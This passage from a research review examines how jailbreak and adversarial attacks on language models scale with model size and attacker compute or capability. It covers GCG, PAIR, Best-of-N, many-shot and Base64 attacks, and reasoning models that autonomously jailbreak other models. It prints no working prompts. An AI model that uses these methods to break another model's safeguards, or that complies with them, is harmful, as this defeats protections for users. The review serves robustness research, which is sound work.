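| Model ten times as large, twice as many iterations | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 5,000 |

In the last row the defender has gained an advantage because the larger model's line is higher, although each model's line still has a slope of 0.8. In general, if k grows with the number of parameters N as N^g, and the number of rounds stays the same so that D grows in proportion to N, then A grows as N^(g+s). A grows faster than D, which favours the defender, whenever g + s is greater than 1. This happens only if larger models take more iterations to break after the same number of rounds.

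On some tasks, including Spam and IMDB, larger models start out more robust and keep that advantage through training, so their lines sit higher in the plots. Howe and colleagues concluded that attackers outpace defenders at every size they tested, but that larger models might give defenders the advantage in the long run. Tasks like WordLength give no reason to expect such a shift, because larger models start with no advantage on them.

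"The long run" could be very long, because a ratio of 10,000 would take more than 13 tenfold increases in size to disappear if each one halved the defender's disadvantage, as in the last row of the table. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024), a talk by one of the study's authors on its earlier results, was less hopeful than the final paper. Gleave described the balance as strongly in the attacker's favour and little changed by size, because larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. He also pointed out that defence takes orders of magnitude more compute than attack, so the two axes of the plot cover very different ranges.

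### How much the comparison can bear

Much of that gap arises because the plot compares the defender's compute for a whole course of training with the attacker's compute for a single input. Each round of training includes 200 attacks, so the defender's total covers 1,000 attacks for the largest Pythia model, which trains for five rounds, and 12,000 for the smallest, which trains for 60.

However, the defender uses this compute only once, while the attacker uses more for each input, so the attacker's total can catch up. At a 2% success rate, a spammer who doesn't mind which email gets through would need to attack about 50 emails for each success. With the ratio of 10,000 from the example, the spammer's total compute would match the defender's after about 200 successes. Someone who needs one particular input to work could need much more compute than these figures suggest, since the 2% that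 break first are the easiest. On the other hand, Howe and colleagues used a version of GCG that searches for a new string for each input. An attacker who found one string that worked on many inputs would need only one search for all of them.

The slopes also depend on the attacker using the method the defender trained against. When the string moved to 90% of the way through the input, the slopes became worse for the defender. Real attackers can choose where to put their strings, so the main plot probably makes the defence look stronger than it is.

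Small errors could also move the lines. The team tested on 500 examples, so a 2% success rate means about ten successful attacks, and one or two lucky ones can shift a point noticeably. The lines for very different model sizes also barely overlap in compute. Going by the training schedule, the largest Pythia model had used more compute after one round than the smallest used in all 60, so comparing the two at equal compute means extending at least one of the lines.

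The paper's appendix also reports a bug in the code that counted FLOPs, which sometimes undercounted when a test ran on several processors. The bug affected only the 11.6-billion-parameter model. For the plot of attack success against compute on Spam, the team scaled that model's figures so that the same number of iterations took the same fraction of pretraining compute as at other sizes. The correction is reasonable, because that relation should hold for all Pythia models. But part of the largest model's curve depends on this adjustment, and that model matters most to any claim about where the trend is heading.

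The offence-defence plots cover only one kind of defence and three two-way classification tasks, Spam, IMDB and Harmless. Most of that defence's compute goes into searching for attacks, because each attacked example takes many GCG iterations and each iteration tries 128 strings. Howe and colleagues note that other researchers have produced training attacks with less compute by altering a model's internal signals directly instead of searching for text. If such a method gave the same protection for a hundredth of the compute, every line would move two powers of ten to the left, a larger change than any effect of model size in the example above.

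## The computing cost of jailbreaking chat models of different sizes

Howe and colleagues compared attackers' and defenders' compute mainly on classifiers. Research on chat models has concentrated on the attacker's compute, and borrows from security the idea of a work factor, the effort it takes to break a system. Anyone can in principle break a cipher with a 128-bit key by trying every key, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, too many to try in practice. Engineers therefore ask whether an attack is practical, not only whether it is possible.

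A work factor depends on the known attack that takes the least effort. The effort one jailbreak method takes is only an upper limit on what an attacker needs, because someone may later find an easier method.

### One axis for different attacks

*Risk Under Pressure*, by Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, measures this effort in FLOPs. Running a language model over L tokens (a forward pass) takes about

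2 × N × L

operations, where N is the number of parameters, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing gradients takes about twice as much again. FLOPs leave out human ingenuity, memory limits and waiting time, but they allow a comparison between attacks that work in very different ways.

The team tested three attacks. The template attack puts the request into one of eight known templates, such as a role-play, and picks a new one at random for each try. In PAIR, a second language model, with 7 billion parameters, rewrites the request after each refusal. GCG tests 128 candidate strings at every step, and the team counted its gradient calculation as three more passes through the model.

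One template try against a 7-billion-parameter target that writes 250-token replies takes 2 × 7 billion × 250 operations, or 3.5 trillion (3.5 TFLOPs). One GCG step runs the same model 131 times over about 100 tokens, which takes about 183 TFLOPs. After each try, a separate 8-billion-parameter model judges whether the reply was harmful, and the attacker's total includes that compute too.

The main measure, compute to 50% success, is the average compute used per request at the smallest query budget with which the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. The attacker may query the target up to ten times per request and stops at the first success.

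### Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

On 200 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench, the safety-trained Qwen2.5 models gave these results:

| Attack | 0.5B (TFLOPs to 50%) | 3B | 7B | Rise from 0.5B to 7B | Success within ten queries, 0.5B and 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% and 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% and 97% |
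| Templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% and 94% |

On a second benchmark, which shares some requests with the first, the increases were nearly the same, at 19.8 times for GCG and 2.7 times for templates.

Part of the contrast between GCG and templates comes from how compute was counted. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each pass through it takes 14 times the compute. Dividing GCG's 20-fold rise in compute by 14 leaves a factor of 1.4 for extra steps. The same division for templates gives 0.2. That would mean the larger model broke in a fifth as many tries, which can't be right because the attack broke it less often.

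The judge explains the odd result, because it uses the same compute per call whatever the size of the target. The paper gives the judge's input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, or about 32 TFLOPs a call, but this is more than the total of 8.2 TFLOPs. According to an appendix, the team cut the request and reply to a combined 2,500 characters, which is far shorter. Another result limits the judge's compute more tightly, because templates reached 50% on an 8-billion-parameter model without safety training using 9.2 TFLOPs. The target's reply took at least 2.9 of these, so the judge took at most 6.3.

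If the judge takes 6 TFLOPs a call and replies run to 250 tokens, the template figures break down as follows:

| Templates | 0.5B | 7B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's compute per try | 0.25 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Target and judge per try | 6.25 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Reported compute to 50% | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| Implied number of tries | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Target's compute to 50%, without the judge | 0.33 | 8.4 | about 25 |

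The judge used nearly all of the compute spent on attacking the smallest model. Without the judge, the template attack's compute rises about 25-fold, because the larger model takes 14 times as much compute to run and the attack needs 1.8 times as many tries. The same calculation for GCG gives a rise of about 28-fold, from the same 14-fold increase and twice as many steps. The two attacks therefore differ much less than the figures of 20 and 2.8 suggest.

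These are rough estimates. If the judge used anywhere from 4 to 6.3 TFLOPs, there would be 1.6 to 1.9 times as many template tries. The team also tested only a few query budgets (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), so an attack's success rate could be well above 50% at the first budget where it was recorded as reaching that level. GCG's compute may rise more than 28-fold. It broke the model without safety training using 59.3 TFLOPs, less than a single search step should take, so its first query apparently involved no search. If so, the rise is nearer 40-fold. GCG also failed on 27% of requests to the 7B model within ten queries, compared with 6% for templates, so size does seem to help more against GCG on the hardest requests.

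The method that needs the least computation matters most to an attacker. With that method, jailbreaking the 7B model on half the requests took 22.8 TFLOPs per request, which one current data-centre chip can perform in under a second. An attacker can also avoid some of the computation by transferring an attack from a small surrogate model.

### Models of one size at different stages of training

The same study compared four versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. Because the versions are the same size, the compute needed to run the target and the judge can explain little of the difference between them. The base version had only been pretrained. The other versions added, in turn, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)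 on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Version | GCG (TFLOPs to 50%) | PAIR | Templates | Template success within ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% |
| SFT | not reached | not reached | 52.4 | 50% |
| DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 67% |
| RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 90% |

The model was hardest to break after SFT, and the two later stages undid part of the protection. The final version, which developers normally release, took half as much compute to break with templates as the SFT version. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data included few attacks and that RLVR rewards correct answers but not refusals, but they did not test either explanation. With templates, going from the base model to SFT raised the compute an attacker needed by a factor of 5.7, twice the rise from a fourteenfold increase in size among Qwen2.5 models.

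Extra safety training can also make a model harder to break with one attack and easier with another. One version of Qwen3-4B had further reinforcement learning for safety, based on attacks in ordinary language. PAIR needed 44.8 TFLOPs against this retrained version, up from 31.3 against the original. GCG never reached a 50% success rate against the original, but reached it against the retrained version with 189 TFLOPs. Protection also varied by subject, with template attacks on the retrained version needing about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime.

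### Attack compute and diminishing returns

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four kinds of attack on a FLOPs axis: gradient-style optimisation, prompts that a model refines itself, selection from many samples, and genetic search, which mutates and recombines prompts. They fitted each attack's success score with a saturating exponential, a curve of the general form

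S(C) = S_max × (1 − e^(−C/C₀))

where C is the attacker's compute, S_max the ceiling and C₀ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. Each further C₀ of compute closes about 63% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. An attacker who is already close to the ceiling gains more by changing methods than by spending more.

*Risk Under Pressure* found that prompt-based attacks used compute most efficiently. To find out why, the team started prompt-based and optimisation-based attacks from the same state and compared their next moves. The prompt-based attacks made more progress. They were also among the stealthiest. Misinformation was generally easier to obtain than other kinds of harmful content. The study covered several model families and sizes, but its main findings do not include an effect of target size.

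### Asking again with small changes

An attacker can also keep sending variations of a request until one works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) did this by making random changes, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals. With up to 10,000 versions of each request, they got OpenAI's GPT-4o to comply with 89% of 159 HarmBench requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 78%. Both were leading models in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with only 0.6% when asked once in plain wording. Resending a successful version worked only about 20% of the time, so the method seems to succeed mainly by adding randomness, and the particular changes matter little.

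For most models the attack success rate (ASR) followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

Once the attack has worked on most requests, −log(ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate, almost equals the share of requests on which it has not yet worked, so that share follows roughly the same power law. Using results from 1,000 tries, the team predicted the success rate on text requests after 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

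A power law is surprising here. If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this exponential fall for individual requests and traced the power law to averaging over easy and hard requests.

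Suppose half of all requests succeed 10% of the time per try, a quarter succeed 1% of the time, an eighth 0.1%, and so on, with each group ten times harder and half as large as the one before:

| Tries | Easiest group still unbroken | Next group still unbroken | All requests still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 16% |
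| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 8% |

In each group, the number of unbroken requests falls quickly once the attacker has made enough tries for that group. As long as some very hard requests remain, the total number of unbroken requests halves with each tenfold increase in tries, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. Llama 3 8B had no such requests, since the attack broke every request within the budget, and the success rate against this model rose faster than any power law.

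The mix of easy and hard requests can also reverse a ranking of attacks as the number of tries grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random character changes and strings from a specially trained model as attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The strings worked more often on the first try, but by the fifteenth the character changes had succeeded on more requests. After 1,000 tries, the character changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the strings on 75%.

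Feng and colleagues also derived the power law by assuming that the chance of success per try follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The average error was 12 points for a simpler method that uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate. That method predicts that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed.

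The calculation can also start with a target success rate and find the number of tries needed. Breaking 95% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B with character changes took 484 tries per request. At 250 tokens a reply, this takes at most about 1,900 TFLOPs per request, not counting the judge. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts on a 9-billion-parameter model but failed on 12 of 100 requests within 100 tries.

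### A dispute about the shape of the curve

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, added attack strings to requests before sampling repeatedly. Without a string, the share of requests still unbroken after k tries fell roughly as a power law, C · k^(−ν). With a strong one, it fell as

C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

where the last factor is exponential and soon dominates. Their explanation is that without a string, some requests are almost perfectly safe, while a strong string gives every request at least some minimum chance of success. In the example above, a string that raised every request to at least a 1% chance per try would cut the share unbroken after 1,000 tries from 16% to less than 0.005%.

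The change depended on the target model. Attack results on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed from the power law, while those on a much stronger model, which the team calls GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to it. If size caused that difference, repeated attacks would gain far less on larger models. But the two models also differ in developer and safety training, so the comparison can't show whether size was the cause.

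In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the power law and the exponential. Biroli attacked open models with up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests. A power law requires a constant exponent, but the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many tries would break only a fifth of the remaining requests, compared with 99% for an exponent of 2. Biroli's own formula assumes that request difficulty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. Fitted to at most 100 variations, it predicted the share of requests left unbroken by more variations to within a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen2.5 models. The formula of Feng and colleagues was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

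On this account, the exponential stage occurs because the number of test requests is limited. Any benchmark has a hardest request, and once the others have broken, the curve depends only on that request and falls exponentially. When Biroli used larger random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential stage began later, as this explanation predicts. However, an attack string that makes the hardest request easier would also make the stage begin earlier. The contrast that Halder and colleagues found between attacked and unattacked models therefore fits both explanations, and deciding between them would take much larger sets of requests.

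Biroli's evidence has limits. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which an outside attacker cannot do, though a check with character changes gave a similar pattern. In a human audit, only 14% of the Qwen2.5-3B replies that the main automatic judge flagged as harmful were actually harmful. The formula also predicted well with a stricter judge, but the success rates themselves are unreliable.

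Based on the fitted figures, each try has about a 4.6% chance of breaking a typical request on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 1.2% chance on the 7-billion one. Requests also varied more in difficulty on the larger model, so its hardest ones should take many more tries to break. But Biroli tuned the strength of the noise separately for each model, which makes the comparison between sizes uncertain. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model also had a 4.8% chance per try, about the same as the smallest Qwen. Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference between two Llama models with the same defence. Within 100 tries, their strongest attack broke 67% of requests on the 8-billion-parameter model and 22% on a later one with 70 billion.

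## Language models attacking language models: 600 pairings by capability

Compute measures how long an attacker can keep trying, but not how good each attempt is. When a language model writes the attacks, researchers can vary the attacker's skill by using different models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

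### The pairings

The 29 targets ranged from a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, a leading reasoning model of early 2025. The attackers were 22 open models. Models with safety training usually refuse to write attacks, so the team first removed the attackers' refusals. The team measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from engineering to law, on which random guessing scores about 0.11 out of 1.

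The team chose four attack methods that resemble what human attackers do. PAIR rewrites the request after each refusal. TAP explores several rewritings at once and drops the weak ones. PAP uses a persuasion strategy to make the request and does not adapt to refusals. Crescendo works up to the request over several turns of conversation. Each attack had about 25 tries at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and it counted as successful on a request if any try worked. For each pair of models, the team kept the result of the most successful method.

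An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. The rank correlation was above 0.84, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. Using a more capable model to grade replies during the attack did not raise success over 25 tries, so more capable attackers did better because they wrote better prompts.

For each target, the team took the highest success rate any attacker achieved. This rate fell slowly as the target's score rose to the best attacker's (0.62), and quickly above that. An S-shaped curve explained 83% of the variation after the team excluded four early Llama models. The most capable targets were closed models, which the team attacked with only PAIR and TAP to save money. With fewer methods, attackers had fewer chances to succeed, so these targets may look somewhat more robust than they are.

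Attackers' scores in social-science subjects, such as psychology, predicted their success better than their scores in science and engineering did. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that attacking a model and answering psychology questions both draw on an understanding of how people think. The evidence is only suggestive, because a model that does well in one subject tends to do well in the others, and a multiple-choice exam does not measure persuasion.

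### The capability gap

To predict the result of a pairing, the team put both exam scores on a logit scale, the logarithm of the odds, and subtracted:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(attack success rate) = k · gap + b

Each target has its own k and b. The slope k measures how much an attacker gains from being more capable, and b sets the success rate of an attacker exactly as capable as the target. The straight line becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when converted back to percentages.

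For example, the target Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.41, which is −0.36 on the logit scale. The strongest attacker, Qwen2.5 72B, scores 0.62 (logit 0.49), so its gap is 0.85. Vicuna 7B, a model from 2023, scores 0.21 (logit −1.32), so its gap is −0.96. For this target, k is 1.45 and b is −0.43, which gives predicted success rates of 69% for Qwen2.5 72B and 14% for Vicuna 7B.

The same calculation for other targets, using the team's fitted lines, shows what size does within a family:

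| Target (MMLU-Pro score) | Vicuna 7B attacks (0.21) | Llama 3.1 8B attacks (0.40) | Qwen2.5 72B attacks (0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B (0.16) | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (0.45) | 59% | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (0.63) | 27% | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (0.41) | 14% | 38% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (0.59) | 22% | 56% | 85% |

A larger Qwen2.5 model is much harder for a weak attacker to break but hardly any harder for a strong one. In the Llama 3.1 family, the larger model is easier to break for all three attackers. *RedTWIZ* (2025) cites a similar result for PAIR, which succeeded on 18.7% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 36% to Llama 3.3 70B, although GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 17%. The trend across all 29 targets therefore does not reliably hold within a model family, and part of it probably reflects how much safety training different developers did.

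The capability gap between attacker and target also doesn't fully predict attack success. An attacker as capable as its target should succeed on 79% of requests against the smallest Qwen2.5 model but 94% against the largest. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) likewise found it much more feasible to turn recent models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, against copies of themselves than older ones, such as GPT-4.

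### A forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used their results to predict how often a human attacker would succeed against future models. They assumed the human would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro and applied the median line for all targets except the outliers, with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. As models pass the human score, the capability gap between attacker and target turns negative and the predicted success rate falls.

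How soon it falls depends on what −0.79 stands for. If it is b in the formula above, a person breaks 31% of requests on an equally capable model. But in the paper's table of individual fits, the median b for the 23 targets other than the outliers is +1.23, which gives 77%. The two figures nearly agree if −0.79 is instead the gap at which half of all requests break:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Human success if −0.79 is b | Human success if −0.79 is the gap at 50% |
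|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% | 94% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% | 80% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% | 51% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% | 6% |

Human attackers lose effectiveness on both readings, but on the second they still break half of all requests to a model that scores 0.95.

The steep fall at the top also depends on the logit scale, which stretches small differences between scores near 1. The team also tried a plain ratio of scores, which fitted the data slightly better (average R² of 0.66, versus 0.64 for the logit). On that scale, even a perfect score of 1 is only 0.11 above the human's, so attack success would probably level off instead of falling towards zero. The team preferred the logit because they expected it to work better for future models, but they had too few targets near the top to check.

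MMLU-Pro is also a poor measure of how much work a developer put into defence. The fitted lines suggest that an equally capable attacker would break 94% of requests on Qwen2.5 7B but under 2% on Llama 2 7B, a much less capable model. Meta had trained Llama 2 to refuse so readily that it sometimes rejected harmless questions. The three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B are the four outliers, and later Llama models follow the general trend. Heavy safety training can evidently outweigh a large difference in capability, so future robustness would depend on what developers choose to do.

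The reasoning models among the targets resemble future models most closely, but they fit the pattern less well. For o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, R² was only 0.47, and the slopes were 1.01 and 1.18, well below the 1.73 in the forecast. With a flatter slope, an attacker loses effectiveness more slowly as it falls behind the target in capability.

Finally, the forecast holds the attacker's ability fixed, but people learn from one success and reuse the trick on other requests, which the four attack methods do not do. People can also use AI tools, so their effective ability rises with the best model available to them. Panfilov and colleagues expect automated attacks to take over much of the testing that people do now. They also warn that each stronger open model puts systems already in use at greater risk. In the example above, Llama 3.1 8B went from 14% to 69% vulnerable solely because the attacker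 improved.

### Which robustness tests track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had earlier asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that a higher number always meant a safer model:

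| Robustness test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | −28.4% | −9.2% |

ANLI and the two versions of AdvGLUE are fixed sets of language questions that people or programs made difficult for earlier models. More capable models do better on them largely because they are better at the underlying questions. A developer could therefore raise its scores on these tests just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

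In Ren and colleagues' study, more capable models did somewhat worse on all three jailbreak tests. Panfilov and colleagues cite the study in support of their finding that capable targets are harder to break, but its correlations are in the opposite direction. They are also weak, and with only 26 models the smaller ones could be due to chance. The studies may conflict because Ren and colleagues reused jailbreaks made for other models, whereas Panfilov and colleagues' attackers adapted to each target. It may also matter that Ren and colleagues included Llama 2, a robust model with low capability, while Panfilov and colleagues left models of that kind out of their curve for targets.

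### Reasoning models as attackers

An attacker may not need a special method. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak a target, then let them plan and hold a ten-turn conversation on their own. The researchers tested nine targets on 70 harmful requests and counted only answers that received the highest harm score.

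The headline success rate of 97.14% counts a request as broken if any of the 36 pairings succeeded, which happened for 68 of the 70 requests, so it is not the success rate of a typical attack. DeepSeek-R1 broke 90% of the requests on at least one of the nine targets, compared with 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 13% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Attack skill therefore depends on more than general ability, at least when nobody has prepared a model for the task.

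The targets differed even more. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximally harmful answer to 2.86% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers only about 4% of the time. Newer targets were not reliably safer, since Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, gave maximally harmful answers to 33% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, to 71%.

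Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "alignment regression" for the danger that each generation of reasoning models could break the safety training of earlier ones. Their results show that capable models can do this with little human help. But the study included only four attackers, of similar age, so it doesn't establish a trend over generations.

### Attackers trained for the job

Training can make a model much better at attacking than its score on a general exam would suggest. According to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers have trained attackers with only a billion parameters to jailbreak much larger models.

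OpenAI has trained an attacker at the largest scale so far. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Their attacker, GPT-Red, mainly learned prompt injection. In each exercise, it could change one item that a target would read, such as a search result, and test drafts on the target before submitting a final version. GPT-Red earned a reward if the attack worked, and the target earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. Attacker and targets improved together. The team used many different targets because an attacker trained against only one tended to repeat one kind of trick.

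The team then compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025 and GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it could not test its draft attacks, and better when it could. GPT-Red did best. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. This low rate is partly due to that training, so it does not show how much protection came from greater capability. When the team tested GPT-5.6 on strong attacks and whole types of task that the team had kept out of training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks.

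AI systems can also improve the attack method itself. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite an attack program and study which attacks failed. On models it had not practised on, average success was 17 points higher than with the best existing method. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) started from a library of more than 30 published white-box algorithms and designed new ones. Against an open safety model from OpenAI, their best algorithm succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. Once an agent has written an attack program, an attacker with much less skill can run it.

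Weak attackers still sometimes succeed against much stronger models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used open models with 27 and 32 billion parameters to attack three far more capable Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models agreed. With TAP and PAP combined, the attackers succeeded 5.8% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.7% against Fable 5 and 8.2% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco used a newer attacker for Fable 5.1, so some of the rise may reflect a better attacker rather than a weaker target. Most of the rise came from PAP, whose success rate was 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. TAP's rate rose from 5.0% to 8.8%.

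## Attacks that work better on more capable models

Panfilov and colleagues' attackers wrote in ordinary language, which every target could follow. Other attacks require the target to decode a cipher, learn a pattern from hundreds of examples or keep track of many instructions at once. A model that can't do this gives no harmful answer, however poor its safety training, because it never gets as far as understanding the request. The chance that such an attack succeeds is a product of two factors:

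P(success) = P(model understands the request) × P(model answers, given that it understands)

Greater ability raises the first factor but may lower the second if the model also gets better at noticing harm, so attack success can rise or fall as models improve.

### Encoded requests

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. The first, competing objectives, is a conflict between refusing harmful requests and other training objectives, such as following instructions and continuing text plausibly. One attack exploits this conflict by telling the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. Larger models have the same conflict because it comes from what training rewards.

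The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. The standard example is Base64, a code that programmers use to write data as ordinary characters. Large models learn to read Base64 from internet text, but their safety training probably included no harmful requests written in it.

The team tried 30 attacks on 32 harmful requests, most of which OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own safety tests, and labelled the replies by hand. These are some of the results for two OpenAI models from early 2023:

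| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo answered | refused | unclear | GPT-4 answered | refused | unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 97% | 0% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| Request in Base64 | 0% | 53% | 47% | 9% | 88% | 3% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 97% | 3% | 0% | 75% | 19% | 6% |

When both the request and the reply had to be in Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a clear response to only three of the 32 requests and answered one (3% of the total). GPT-4 gave a clear response to all 32 and answered 11 (34%). Both models therefore answered about a third of the requests they seem to have understood, although three requests are too few to establish a rate. The increase in answered requests came almost entirely from better understanding.

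The role-play prompt worked better on the weaker model. GPT-4's greater ability changed which attacks worked, but for each model, at least one attack still succeeded on every request. Wei and colleagues concluded that some vulnerabilities emerge only with scale, but the two models they compared also differed in safety training. The comparison therefore shows how ability can help an attacker, but not how much of the difference came from size.

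### Learning from hundreds of examples

During 2023, the longest context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) describes an attack that this growth made possible. The attacker writes a long, made-up conversation in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, and puts the real request at the end. The model continues the pattern, just as it would learn a harmless task from examples in its prompt.

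Against Anthropic's Claude 2.0, success depended heavily on the number of examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The examples didn't have to cover the same subject as the final request, provided they were varied enough. The team also measured the probability P that the model assigned to a particular harmful reply. On average it followed a power law in the number of examples n:

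−log P = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start, α is how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is a floor that more examples can't get below. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher α and needed fewer examples to reach a given probability.

Ordinary safety training raised C, which made the attack harder to start, but did not reduce α, so each extra example still helped the attacker as much as before. The same happened when the team trained models specifically to resist attacks with up to ten examples and then tested them with up to 30.

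A made-up case shows why this matters more for a larger model. Suppose K is zero and safety training doubles C from 10 to 20:

| Model | Examples for a 50% chance when C = 10 | When C = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learner (α = 0.3) | about 7,300 | about 74,000 |
| Fast learner (α = 0.6) | about 85 | about 270 |

The same safety training makes the attacker do ten times as much work against the model that learns slowly, but only three times as much against the one that learns quickly. A short context window could still block the attack on either model, but would also make the model less useful.

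It is less clear that larger models always learn faster from examples. Anil and colleagues also fitted results from an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on two ordinary benchmarks, one of factual questions and one of school mathematics. A single α fitted every size, so the larger models did better from the start but did not improve faster. The paper labels the Claude 2.0 models from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out how quickly α grows with size.

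Learning from harmless examples follows similar power laws, so a defence that stopped models learning from the prompt would probably damage a useful skill. One defence instead placed a warning before and after the attacker's text. For attacks with 205 examples, it cut the success rate on deception requests from 61% to 2%, but the team did not test how the warnings affected ordinary use.

### Instructions hidden in documents

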